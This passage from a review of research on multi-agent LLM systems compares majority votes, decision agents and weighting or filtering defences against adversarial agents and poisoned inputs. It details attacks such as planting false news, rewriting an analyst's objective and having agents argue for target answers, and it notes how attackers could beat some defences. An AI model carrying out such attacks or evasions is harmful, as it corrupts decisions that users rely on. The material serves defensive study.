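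The multiple-choice result deserves less weight because accuracy was very low, and a ranking of methods that do no better than chance is little help in choosing one. With one to four adversaries, the simpler strategies never scored above 24%, while random guessing among four options would score 25%. A separate coordinator model that read the agents' answers and wrote the final one scored only 17.5% with Qwen2.5 7B and three adversaries.

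A smaller test in the same paper is one of the few direct comparisons of an agent before and after it reads adversarial peers. On 50 programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, a Llama 3.2 agent with 3 billion parameters scored 0.32 before communication and 0.16 after it, whether messages passed along a chain or between randomly linked agents. The difference is only eight solutions, so the true loss could be considerably smaller or larger.

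The results of Ko and colleagues and of Ebrahimi and colleagues are therefore compatible. An honest agent that has read the adversaries' messages should still be more accurate than a majority vote if the adversaries agree on a target answer and stick to it. If they give different answers or change their answers, the vote recovers, but the agent may already have abandoned a correct answer.

### Corrupted inputs and corrupted agents

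*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compared voting with a decision agent, in the more realistic setting of a simulated trading desk. Three analyst agents read market data, social media and news, and each day the system had to buy, sell or hold an asset. In one version the analysts voted, and in another a decision agent read their reports and chose. The test covered five assets over 61 trading days in early 2026.

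In one scenario, the attacker planted false or manipulative items in 10% of what the news or social-media analyst read. In another, the attacker changed the market analyst's objective. The attack success rate is the share of days on which the attack changed the decision to the attacker's choice, excluding days when the system would have made that choice anyway. An attack can count as successful even if the resulting decision, such as buying, turns out to be right.

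The table shows the success rates with GPT-4.1 when one analyst was compromised.

| Attacker's aim | Compromised analyst | Vote | Decision agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | News | 44.2% | 23.6% |
| Buy | Social media | 51.2% | 33.2% |
| Buy | Market | 9.5% | 61.6% |
| Sell | News | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Sell | Social media | 1.6% | 21.0% |
| Sell | Market | 0.3% | 55.7% |

When the attacker wanted the system to buy, compromising one of the three analysts swung the vote about half the time. On 44.6% of the relevant days, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so a single corrupted vote completed a majority. Compromising both the news and social-media channels raised the success rate to 68.7%. Attacks aimed at selling almost never swung the vote, because honest analysts rarely favoured selling. The risk therefore depends on how honest analysts usually vote as well as on the attacker's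 share of the votes.

The decision agent resisted the news and social-media attacks better than majority voting when the aim was to buy, but did worse in the other four cases. The market analyst's corrupted report seldom produced a majority vote to buy, yet it changed the decision agent's choice on most days. The report may have included arguments for buying without always recommending it, and those arguments can influence an agent that reads them even when they don't add a vote to buy. With a second model, Qwen3-235B, voting had the lower attack success rate in five of six cases, although some of those rates are based on only about 45 days.

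The majority vote earned more than the decision agent without an attack, but less when an attacker tried to make the system buy. Without an attack, the vote's returns beat simply holding the assets by 12.3 percentage points, and the decision agent's beat it by 5.4. The news attack reduced these margins to 0.3 and 1.4 points, respectively, and the social-media attack reduced them to −0.1 and 3.9. One quarter of trading in five assets is too little to show that this pattern would last.

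Na and colleagues also compared each team with a single agent given the same model and inputs. Attacks aimed at buying succeeded 70.2% of the time against the single GPT-4.1 agent and 29.1–48.1% of the time against the four team designs. With Qwen, they succeeded 87.9% of the time against the single agent and 60.1–82.2% of the time against the teams.

This comparison mainly shows that dividing the sources among several agents limits the damage from a bad source. It is weak evidence against relying on one trusted agent shielded from its peers, because the single agent here had no peers and read the corrupted material directly. In the team, false news reached only the news analyst, and two other analysts with clean sources could counter it. The comparison also pools the planted items with the changed objective, which compromises the single agent itself.

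Corrupted inputs and corrupted agents need different defences. An agent with a corrupted input still tries to answer correctly, but from false evidence, and every other agent that reads the same source may make the same mistake. Cutting that agent off from its teammates doesn't help and may remove the only clean information it has. A corrupted agent pushes for a wrong answer even if its evidence is sound, and isolating the decision agent from the corrupted one removes that influence entirely. The attack share describes the problem of corrupted agents well but that of corrupted inputs badly, because one false document can mislead any number of honest agents.

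The danger is greatest when the agent making the final decision is corrupted. In a longer version of the trading system, a risk manager made the final choice after analysts, researchers and a trader had contributed. Attacks on the risk manager succeeded on 95.5% of days when the aim was to sell and 98.9% when it was to buy. Planting false news got the system to buy only 30.6% of the time, even when 80% of the news items were false. The attack on the risk manager also used an unusually forceful instruction, so we can't conclude from its success that the role itself is weak. Still, the results show that honest work earlier in the process offers little protection once the final decision maker is compromised.

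### When a minority misleads the decider

An adversarial minority can also mislead a decision agent that reads its peers' answers. In a *mixture of agents*, several models answer a request, and further models read those answers and write better ones. The final answer therefore depends on how well a model reads the others' answers, and no vote limits one contributor's influence. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* tested such a system with six agents on AlpacaEval 2.0, which scores open-ended answers by how often a judge prefers them to a reference model's. With Llama 3.1-70B, the win rate was 49.2%. One deceptive agent cut it to 37.9%, which eliminated the entire benefit of using a team. On a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, accuracy fell by 48.5%.

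When one agent in six is adversarial (17%), a majority vote would usually still be right if the other agents are reasonably accurate. But voting cannot easily replace a decision agent here, because open-ended answers rarely match word for word.

The problem persists with newer models. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* tested systems built from models such as GPT-5.6, in which a manager agent summarised the work of ten agents. With two of the ten malicious, attacks on news tasks prevented a correct final answer 61% of the time and produced the attacker's chosen answer 49% of the time. Those figures are for attackers who didn't know which model the manager used, how it combined the responses or what the honest agents had written. The attackers tailored their messages to mislead a manager, so they were probably more persuasive than the adversaries in Ko and colleagues' study, which only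 argued for a given option.

An outside judge with access to the original evidence should be harder to fool. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with a majority vote. Five honest analyst agents read a social-media feed in which every post was true but the selection suggested a false rumour. Most were still misled, about 74% of the time with commercial models and 71% with open ones. Then either a majority vote among the five or an AI judge that saw both the feed and the analysts' reports decided whether to accept the rumour.

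Both the majority vote and the judge accepted the false claim in well over half of the cases, and the judge did only modestly better. This is less surprising given that the judge was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which believed the false claims 77% of the time when Hu and colleagues used it as an analyst. A stronger judge might have done better. Among the analysts, the rate of believing false claims ranged from 42% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 92% for Claude 3 Haiku.

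The judge's evidence came from the same misleading feed as the analysts' reports, so checking the reports against the posts would have confirmed only that each post was real. To expose the rumour, the judge would have needed information from outside the feed. Asking analysts to reason step by step didn't help, and in a test on one news event, it caused two models to be misled 3 to 5 points more often.

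### When a decision agent keeps its advantage

Three safeguards could preserve an honest decision agent's advantage over the vote when most of the team is adversarial: isolating the agent from its peers, having it answer before it reads their responses, and requiring peers to give reasons it can check.

Ko and colleagues found that an agent working alone beat one exposed to five peers, three of them adversarial, by about 20 points on BBQ and 12 on MMLU-Pro. The HumanEval scores of Ebrahimi and colleagues also suggest that isolation helps. None of the studies in this section compared an isolated agent with a majority vote on the same questions when most agents were adversarial, so the size of the isolated agent's lead over the vote is an estimate. Isolation protects an agent from its peers but, as the trading results show, not from a false document in its own inputs.

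An agent could instead commit to an answer before it reads anything. If that answer is final, this is the same as isolation. If the agent may revise it, the evidence on whether answering first protects the agent is indirect and mixed. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment, agents drafted an answer before exchanging messages, and their accuracy on programming problems still halved. But in *MADBench*, honest agents rarely abandoned a correct first answer. The two experiments differ in model, task and attack, and neither compared agents that answered first with agents that did not, so this safeguard is untested. A simple test would give the same messages to two copies of a decision agent, only one of which has already written down its own answer.

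Experiments have only partly tested whether checkable reasons help a decision agent. They helped o4-mini when the passage contained the answer, but did little for Hu and colleagues' judge, whose evidence was misleading. Even good evidence is not enough if the agent only reads it. On HumanEval, Ebrahimi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a reference solution and a set of tests for each program, and it still often approved code that didn't work. Running the tests would have settled whether the code worked, however many agents vouched for it, but none of these experiments let the decision agent run tests.

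## Rules that weight agents, exclude them or use their reasoning

An operator with no single agent to rely on can replace a plain vote count with a rule that gives agents unequal weights, drops suspected agents before the vote, or uses the reasoning behind each answer. To get past the limit in *The Consensus Trap*, these rules need extra information from a source the attacker doesn't control, so the operator still has to trust that source.

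### The best weights when reliability is known

Nitzan and Paroush worked out in 1982 how best to combine votes on a two-option question if the voters err independently and their reliability is known. An agent that is right with probability $r$ gets the weight

$$w = \log\frac{r}{1-r},$$

and the answer with the larger total wins. As Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, point out, majority voting is the special case in which every agent has the same positive weight.

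The formula follows from Bayes' rule. An agent that is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to vote for A when A is right as when A is wrong, so its vote multiplies the odds of A by four. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into a sum. An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it names.

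Suppose a team has two honest agents, each right 80% of the time, and three adversaries that comply 80% of the time and are therefore right 16% of the time. The weights are 1.39 for an honest agent and −1.66 for an adversary. An adversary's weight is larger in magnitude because being wrong 84% of the time is more informative than being right 80% of the time.

| Honest votes | Adversarial votes | Plain vote | Weighted total for A minus total for B | Weighted result |
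|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | B, B, B | B | 7.75 | A |
| A, B | A, B, B | B | 1.66 | A |
| B, B | A, A, B | B | −4.43 | B |
| B, B | B, B, B | B | 2.20 | A |

In the last row, the team unanimously chooses B, but the rule returns A. This is correct given the weights, which imply odds of about nine to one in favor of A.

Over many questions, the weighted rule is right with probability 0.96, compared with 0.28 for the plain vote against the same adversaries and 0.80 for an isolated decision agent known to be honest. If the adversaries comply only half the time, they are right on 40% of questions and their votes carry much less information. The weighted rule then scores 0.85 and the plain vote 0.62. An attacker who faces correct weights does the most damage by making its agents right half the time, so that their votes carry no information. The two honest agents still score 0.80 in that case,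 with a coin toss to settle disagreements.

The advantage is smaller when there are more options. If an agent that is usually wrong picks B, its vote helps rule out B but doesn't show whether A, C or D is correct.

The weights also have to be up to date. If the operator measured all five agents at 80% accuracy before the attack began, the weights are equal and the rule is a plain majority vote. If somebody later repairs the three compromised agents but leaves their negative weights in place, the team is right only 35% of the time, even though all five agents are honest.

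### Learned weights in a three-agent council

Stan and Napoletano tested this idea on councils of three different models. Those whose size is public have up to 27 billion parameters. The models discussed each question for three rounds using formal moves: an agent could propose an answer, challenge another agent's answer or concede to it. The aggregation rule counts which answers each agent supported or opposed, and weights the counts by the agent's reliability on about 25 questions with known answers. It ignores the text of the arguments and the agents' stated confidence.

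In the attack, one or two of the three agents were adversarial on every question, including the calibration questions. They argued for the most defensible wrong answer, backed each other up and tried to blend in. Between 87% and 100% of the answers they proposed were wrong. The fitted reliability was about 0.18 to 0.24 for these agents and 0.55 to 0.66 for the honest ones, so the adversaries received negative weights.

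The table gives accuracy in percent on two-option claims, on PubMedQA (medical questions answered yes, no or maybe) and on four-option MMLU questions.

| Rule | Claims, 1 adversary | Claims, 2 | PubMedQA, 1 | PubMedQA, 2 | MMLU, 1 | MMLU, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.3 | 36.9 | 44.2 | 20.9 | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| One reliability per agent | 79.4 | 73.4 | 60.8 | 47.1 | 73.3 | 69.8 |
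| Error table per agent | 81.2 | 89.2 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 75.2 | 72.1 |
| Logistic regression on the same counts | 81.4 | 86.5 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 81.3 | 74.3 |
| Mixture of agents, reading the arguments | 56.1 | 48.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Six answers from one model, ignoring the council | 73.6 | 73.6 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 74.6 | 74.6 |

An error table records how often an agent picks each answer for each possible correct answer. It can capture a habit that a single reliability score can't, such as saying "no" whenever the truth is "maybe". The table helped most on PubMedQA, where "yes" means the same thing in every question. Ordinary regression did better than the table on MMLU, where option B is a different answer in each question.

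On the two-option claims, the error tables were more accurate with two adversaries (89.2%) than with none (75.8%). The experiment probably exaggerates this benefit. The honest models were right only about 70% of the time on these claims, so adversaries that were nearly always wrong must have known the answers in advance. In the running example, an adversary that must work out the answer itself before reporting the opposite has a reliability of 0.2. Correct weights then restore the team's accuracy only to 0.942, the same as that of five honest agents.

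The method in the last row of the table is the closest here to an isolated decision agent. It beat the majority vote in every column, and with two adversaries it was at least as accurate as weighting by a single reliability. Part of its advantage came from a stronger model that merged its six answers. It was also not exposed to the attack, because the adversaries were in the council, whose answers it did not use. When Stan and Napoletano put the same adversary inside this method instead, its accuracy collapsed.

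Discussion made the weighted rule less accurate under attack. With two adversaries, weighting by a single reliability scored 93.3% on the claims when it used only the agents' first answers and 73.6% when it used all three rounds. Honest agents changed their answers when the adversaries challenged them together, so votes that the rule weighted heavily became less reliable. An operator who weights agents should therefore collect their answers before discussion begins.

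The labelled questions are essential because agreement alone doesn't show which group is honest. A standard method that estimates reliability only from agreement favoured the larger group, scoring 17.8% on the claims with two adversaries and 0.1% on MMLU.

As with any test of past accuracy, the operator has to trust the labelled questions and assume that each agent will keep behaving as it did on them. Stan and Napoletano add that if the attacker moves between agents from one question to the next, past answers provide little basis for weighting individual agents.

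### Credibility scores learned during use

Ebrahimi and colleagues update the weights as the team works, so the method needs no separate calibration set. Each agent starts with a credibility score, such as 0.5. The system then repeats four steps for every question.

1. The agents answer, usually after exchanging messages, and the system combines their answers using the current scores. One way is to represent each answer as a vector, take the average weighted by credibility, and return the answer closest to it. The other is to give the answers and scores to a coordinator model, which writes the final answer.
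2. A judge model marks the team's answer, giving a reward $r_t$ between −1 (bad) and 1 (good).
3. The system estimates how much each agent contributed to that answer. If the agents haven't communicated, it can calculate a Shapley value, which averages the difference an agent's answer makes to the reward over all the smaller teams it could join. Otherwise, a judge reads the messages and assigns the contributions.
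4. The system updates each agent's credibility $C_i$ from its contribution $c_i$, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the speed of change:

$$C_i^{\text{new}} = C_i^{\text{old}}\,(1 + \eta\, c_i\, r_t).$$

An honest minority could gain control as the scores are updated. For example, with a learning rate of 0.5, three adversaries might each contribute 0.3 to a wrong answer while two honest agents contribute 0.05 each. A reward of −1 then lowers each adversary's score from 0.5 to 0.425 and each honest agent's to 0.488. After three such questions, the scores are 0.307 and 0.463, so the two honest agents together slightly outweigh the three adversaries. But if the judge mistakes the wrong answers for good ones and gives a reward of 1 each time, the scores rise to 0.760 and 0.538, which increases the adversaries' advantage.

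These scores normally stay positive, so the rule can shrink an adversary's influence towards zero but never counts its vote as evidence against the answer it chose. The rule therefore can't match the best weights when adversaries are reliably wrong, but it also does less harm if a low-scoring agent turns out to be honest.

On MMLU questions about mathematics and statistics, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of 31% as the number of adversaries among the five agents rose from one to four. The simpler strategies reached at most 24%. The steadiness is encouraging, but 31% is not far above guessing.

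Adding credibility scores to the same coordinator helped more in other tests. With three adversaries and randomly linked agents, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 10.5 points to 75.5% with Qwen2.5 7B, and by 8 points to 47.5% with Llama 3.2 3B. When the agents answered independently, Llama gained only 2 to 6 points on the mathematics and multiple-choice benchmarks.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute plain voting's lead on GSM8K to mistakes in judging each agent's contribution to a long calculation, which sometimes led the coordinator to favour an adversary. On the programming problems, the credibility-weighted coordinator scored 0.16 when the agents communicated in a chain and 0.12 when the links were random, no better than the exposed single agent. The judge often approved wrong code, so the credibility updates were based on little accurate information.

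The operator must trust this judge and, in the second version, the coordinator too. The drop of 54% with a weaker judge shows how much the approach depends on the judge's quality. It makes the most sense if marking an answer is much easier than producing one, or if the operator can replace the judge with real feedback, such as whether a program later failed.

### Dropping agents before the vote

A more drastic option is to exclude suspected agents. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, a defence that looks for false statements in each agent's messages. A verifier model marks every sentence as true or false and gives a confidence value. STAR adds up the values for the sentences marked false and flags the agent if the total is above 0.3. It then attaches corrections to that agent's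 message before the others read it, and leaves flagged agents out of the final vote.

Luo and colleagues tested STAR on teams of five with two adversaries, using three models and three question sets. Averaged over independent and cooperative attacks, STAR raised accuracy from 33.0% without a defence to 69.8%. Their ablation results can be used to separate the effects of the defence's two parts.

| Version | Average accuracy |
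|---|---|
| No defence | 33.0% |
| Exclusion from the vote only | 45.0% |
| Corrected messages only | 63.8% |
| Both | 69.8% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting messages during the discussion. This is less surprising given that the verifier sees the question and writes a correct statement for each error, which comes close to solving the problem for the team.

Luo and colleagues report that STAR flagged more than 70% of the adversarial agents in every setting. This figure doesn't measure how many honest agents STAR flagged by mistake. Such mistakes are a concern because the threshold is low. A single sentence marked false with a confidence of 0.4 is enough to exclude an agent, and a longer explanation contains more sentences that the verifier could mark false.

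STAR's method does not require an honest majority, because the verifier judges what each agent wrote, not how many others agree. But the largest attack in the tests was three adversaries out of seven, so its performance against an adversarial majority is unknown. In the running example with three adversaries, a filter that removed each adversary with 70% probability would raise the vote's accuracy from 0 to about 0.62, if it never removed an honest agent and a coin toss settled ties. If it also removed each honest agent 20% of the time, regardless of its answer, accuracy would be just over 0.5. An isolated agent known to be honest would still do better, at 0.80.

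STAR roughly doubles the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) per question. The operator has to trust the verifier's knowledge of the subject and its ability to ignore persuasive falsehoods.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* avoids a central verifier by having every agent check its neighbours. Each agent scores the answers it receives, ignores up to $F$ of those that score below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. In a test on 100 competition mathematics problems, a majority vote of the honest agents was right 78–79% of the time, compared with 38–49% for an earlier method that relied on agents' self-reported confidence. Only one of the seven agents was adversarial, although two of the honest ones ran on a weaker model. The operator must know how many bad neighbours an agent may have and trust honest agents to recognise a better answer than their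 own.

### Flagging agents that deviate from the rest

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, look for suspicious patterns of agreement. Their method gives each agent a score of +1 if its last answer matches the team's final answer and −1 if it doesn't. A separate model rates every message +1 if the recipient agreed with the sender, −1 if it disagreed and 0 if neither. The method then works backwards from the final answer, giving each earlier message credit based on these ratings and its recipients' scores. A sender's score rises when a recipient that scored +1 agreed with it or one that scored −1 disagreed.

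After averaging each agent's scores over the rounds, the method measures how far the agent is from its teammates. If $S_i$ is the average score of agent $i$ in a team of $N$, its deviation is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}|S_i-S_j|.$$

Wu and colleagues flag any agent with a deviation of at least 1.5 and remove its messages. In teams of five GPT-4o agents without a hierarchy, an attack lowered accuracy on MMLU from 88.4% to 76.3%, and the method raised it to 85.4%. The method identified attackers correctly about 91% of the time and took 9% longer than running the team without a defence. Against attackers who knew how the scoring worked, accuracy was 83%.

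These results depend on the final answer being a good reference point, and it isn't one once adversaries control the vote. Suppose all honest agents give the right answer, all adversaries give the target answer, and the majority vote decides. The winning side gets +1 and the losing side gets −1.

| Adversaries out of five | Deviation of an adversary | Deviation of an honest agent | Flagged agents |
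|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | The adversary |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Both adversaries |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Both honest agents |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | The honest agent |

With three adversaries, the method removes both honest agents and leaves a unanimous team of attackers. Working backwards through the discussion doesn't help in this case. If each side agrees internally, rejects the other side's messages and never changes its answer, the winners score +1 in every round and the losers −1, so the deviations stay the same. This is the same label swap as in the proof about symmetric rules, applied to a more elaborate calculation.

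Wu and colleagues place attacks "exceeding the Byzantine threshold" outside the scope of their work, so failure under such attacks would be a limit of the method rather than a mistake in their results. The operator has to trust the model that rates the messages and assume that most agents are honest. If the operator can check the final answer independently, the method might still help trace which agents caused an error.

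### Taking turns on one answer

*The Consensus Trap* proposes a method that lets honest agents intervene while the team is still reasoning. The agents take turns adding to a single text, up to 100 tokens at a time in the main experiments, and each agent reads everything written so far before adding to it. If an adversary writes a false equation, the next honest agent can write "wait" and correct it, and later agents read the correction too. The team produces five such texts and takes a majority vote over their final answers.

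An honest minority can prevail if its corrections are stronger than the adversaries' distortions, a condition that Proposition 2 in the paper makes precise. Let $V$ measure how far the text so far favours a wrong answer, with lower values being better. Let $R_H$ be the smallest average reduction in $V$ from an honest turn, and $D_C$ the largest average increase from an adversarial turn. In one full cycle, all $N$ agents take a turn, so $N(1-s)$ turns are honest and $Ns$ are adversarial. The expected change therefore satisfies

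$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta V] \le -N(1-s)R_H + NsD_C.$$

The text improves on average whenever the right-hand side is negative, that is, when

$$s < \frac{R_H}{R_H + D_C}.$$

This limit is above one half if an honest turn does more good than an adversarial turn does harm. With three adversaries out of five agents, the condition is $2R_H > 3D_C$, so the good from an honest turn must be more than 1.5 times the harm from an adversarial turn. With four adversaries, it must be more than four times the harm.

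The proposition assumes that honest turns always help on average, which is much of what needs to be shown. It also covers only the average change over a cycle and doesn't guarantee a correct final answer. It is useful because its assumption can be tested, and the researchers did so on 32 algebra questions with Llama-3.3-70B and three adversaries. After each turn, they measured how strongly a copy of the model without the attack instruction favoured the correct answer over the target. In complete cycles, an honest turn raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.352 on average, and an adversarial turn lowered them by 0.047. The net gain over two honest and three adversarial turns was 0.564, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.206 to 0.976.

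Adversarial turns did surprisingly little harm, perhaps because a model continuing a sound calculation tends to follow it even when instructed to favour another answer. But these results are averages, and the proposition requires the worst case over all texts the agents might face.

The next table compares this method with a plain vote under the advisory wording, in percent and averaged over the six benchmarks.

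| Model | Vote, 3 adversaries | Taking turns, 3 | Vote, 4 adversaries | Taking turns, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.4 | 78.2 | 7.6 | 53.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 69.7 | 86.1 | 62.9 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.4 | 88.9 | 70.9 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 24.1 | 59.8 | 11.9 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 41.4 | 58.1 | 23.1 | 32.5 |

Taking turns beats voting by an average of 25.1 points when adversaries are the majority. With one or two adversaries, the average gain is 0.1 points, and it depends on gains of 17 and 28 points for Qwen3-30B on Logic-7, where the plain vote scored suspiciously low even without adversaries. Without those two results, taking turns is on average 0.7 points worse than voting. The loss can be much larger for particular models. With two adversaries, Qwen2.5-Coder lost 17 points on algebra and 13 on competition mathematics.

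Taking turns also beat the two-round debate by 21.1 points under an adversarial majority, although the debate allowed twice as much text. Replacing the debate's second round with turn-taking improved the result by 14.8 points, but it was still worse than taking turns from the start. Agents seem to correct an argument more easily before they have read five finished arguments, most of them wrong.

A final vote over several texts can only strengthen whichever answer is more common among them. Under the imperative wording, Llama-4-Scout did better on average with 40 texts than with one when there were three adversaries, but worse when there were four, because too many of the texts then reached the wrong answer.

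In one test, the method took only about 10% longer than a vote with the same limit on output, because the five texts could be processed in parallel and the server reused earlier computation.

An isolated decision agent known to be honest would probably still be more accurate than taking turns. Across the five models, taking turns averaged 74.2% with three adversaries, while all-honest teams scored 89.4% by voting. A generous assumption is that a single decision agent would also score 89.4% when honest. If it were always wrong when compromised, it would need a trust of about 0.83 to equal the turn-taking team. An operator who can't reach that level of trust has good reason to consider taking turns.

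The main weakness is that the adversaries in these experiments didn't try to exploit the procedure. They followed a fixed private instruction favouring a wrong answer and otherwise continued the text normally. As written, the algorithm lets any agent end a text. An attacker who knew this could write the target answer on its first turn and end the text there. A single adversary might therefore determine the answer in every text that reached its turn, making the method weaker than a plain vote. Requiring several agents to agree before a text ends might help, but adversaries could also use that rule to block correct answers.

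The operator has to assume that honest reasoning is more persuasive than dishonest reasoning, and that every agent will follow the procedure. The first assumption is plausible for arithmetic and logic puzzles, where a correction is easy to check. *The Consensus Trap* leaves open-ended tasks and adaptive attackers for future work.

### Judging the disputed steps

Yang and colleagues' AgentAuditor has a separate model, the auditor, decide by examining only the points where agents disagree. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps and merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, forming a tree in which agents share a path until they disagree. At each fork, the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It then chooses the branch with the better facts, arithmetic and logic, and continues until it reaches an answer.

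An auditor may favor the more popular branch. Yang and colleagues therefore trained their auditor on pairs of correct and incorrect branches in which the correct one was sometimes less popular, so that popularity did not reliably indicate the right choice.

They then separated the questions the majority got right from those the majority got wrong but at least one agent got right. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K and AMC, a set of competition problems.

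| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, majority wrong | AMC, majority right | AMC, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Judge reading the full answers | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Model solving the problem again | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

The vote's scores of 100 and 0 follow from how the questions were divided. The large lead over an ordinary judge on GSM8K is more informative. It suggests that comparing specific steps can work much better than comparing whole solutions. The lead on AMC is weaker evidence because it may come from a single question, since scores of 81.8% and 72.7% would fit nine and eight correct answers out of 11.

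AgentAuditor sometimes overturns a correct majority, so whether it beats voting depends on how often the majority is wrong. It beats voting when the majority is wrong on more than about 4% of these questions in GSM8K and more than about 9% in AMC. Honest teams are near these thresholds, which may be why the average gain over voting in the main tests was only about three points. An adversarial majority would be wrong on nearly every question.

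However, Yang and colleagues studied mistakes shared by honest agents, not mistakes planted by adversaries. An adversary could write a branch to mislead the auditor. In some unresolved cases, the system falls back on the most supported answer, which is the target answer if most agents are adversarial. The system also can't help when no agent has found the right answer.

In the running example with three adversaries, at least one honest agent is right 96% of the time. If the auditor handled planted errors as well as it handled honest ones, the team would be right with probability 0.63 at the GSM8K rate and 0.79 at the AMC rate. Both probabilities are far higher than the zero from majority voting, but neither is higher than that of an isolated honest agent. The operator also has to trust the auditor much as they would trust a decision agent, because a compromised auditor can choose the wrong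 branch at every fork.

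## How to compare decision rules fairly across attack levels

Suppose an experimenter uses a majority vote when at most two of the five agents are adversarial, and the answer of one agent known to be honest when three or more are. In the running example, accuracy is then 0.942, 0.819, 0.512, 0.8 and 0.8 as the number of adversaries rises from zero to four. The jump at three adversaries comes entirely from the change of rule. The team gets steadily worse as the attack grows, but on a graph it would seem to recover.

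| Rule | 0 adversaries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote throughout | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.512 | 0 | 0 | 0.455 |
| Honest agent throughout | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Vote, then honest agent from three adversaries | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.512 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Vote, then honest agent from two adversaries | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.832 |
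| Honest agent whenever the vote is 3–2 | 0.881 | 0.794 | 0.768 | 0.640 | 0 | 0.616 |

Moving the switch one step earlier removes the dip, and the team looks almost immune to attack. Both curves require someone to supply the number of adversaries. The rule in the last row uses only the ballots, though it still needs an honest agent to fall back on, and its accuracy drops to zero. With four adversaries the vote is never close, so the system never switches to the honest agent.

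A switching rule is worth testing, but it should have a stated trigger and its own curve, plotted next to the full curves of the rules it combines.

Averaging over attack levels can be similarly misleading. Na and colleagues warn that a linear vulnerability score may miss the reversal that occurs when compromised analysts become a majority. In the running example, the vote is more accurate than an agent picked at random when there are zero, one or two adversaries. Averaged over those three levels, the vote scores 0.758 and the random pick 0.64. Averaged over zero to four adversaries, the vote scores 0.455 and the random pick 0.48, so the ranking depends on which levels are included.

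### Knowledge that only one rule has

Comparing the vote with an agent known to be honest gives one rule a fact that the other lacks. With two adversaries the scores are 0.512 and 0.8, and it is tempting to credit the whole gap to having a single decider. But if the experimenter knows which three agents are honest, a vote among those three is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.896,$$

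which beats the single honest agent by almost ten points. The table shows how much each piece of knowledge is worth with two adversaries.

| What the rule knows | What it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Majority vote | 0.512 |
| Exactly two agents are adversarial | Majority vote, reversed if four or more agree | 0.616 |
| Agent 1 is honest | Follows agent 1 | 0.800 |
| Both of these facts | Follows agent 1 unless three or more others agree with it | 0.872 |
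| Which three agents are honest | Votes among those three | 0.896 |

The reversals look odd but are correct. With only three honest agents, the right answer can never get four votes, so any answer that does must be wrong. (A rule that knew every agent's identity could go further and always return the opposite of what an adversary said, but this works only because the adversaries in the example never give the right answer.)

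The comparison between 0.512 and 0.8 is still legitimate, because an operator may well be able to vouch for one agent but not for three. In that case, the comparison measures the value of that assurance, and a fair report describes it that way rather than as a property of single deciders.

### Unequal models, computation and timing

Using a stronger model only for the decider can change which rule wins. Suppose the decider is honest and right 90% of the time, while the other honest agents are right 80% of the time. With one adversary, the decider beats a vote of ordinary agents by 0.90 to 0.819. If all the honest agents use the stronger model, the vote wins by 0.948 to 0.90. With two adversaries, the decider wins either way, but its lead is 39 points when the voters are ordinary agents and 17 when they use the stronger model. Buying one strong model instead of five may be a sensible use of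 money, but the experiment then compares budgets as well as decision rules.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same difficulty for methods that make teams more efficient by removing agents or the links between them. Each method came with its own prompts, agents and starting network, any of which could have produced the reported gains. The researchers therefore ran five methods with the same model, set of agent types and software. Starting from one reference team of six agents, they varied the network, the number of agents, the number of rounds and access to tools one at a time.

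Zhang and colleagues fix each agent's role in advance, and an experimenter who removes or replaces agents to simulate an attack should do the same. Some systems instead assign roles in list order as they create the agents. If an experimenter removes agent 2 from such a system, agent 3 gets a different prompt, and any change in accuracy could come from the missing agent or from the changed prompt.

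Decision rules rarely use the same amount of computation either. A vote of five needs five answers, while an isolated decision agent needs only one. With the same computation, the trusted agent could answer five times and take the majority. It would score 0.942 at every attack share if its errors were independent, and would stay at 0.8 if it always repeated the same mistake. A real model presumably falls in between, so an isolated agent given five answers might score only slightly below the vote even when nobody attacks.

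The comparison also depends on which tokens are counted. Zhang and colleagues count both the tokens that agents pass to one another and the prompt tokens that a user pays for. One count can fall while the other rises, for example when a method removes links between agents but lengthens the remaining agents' prompts.

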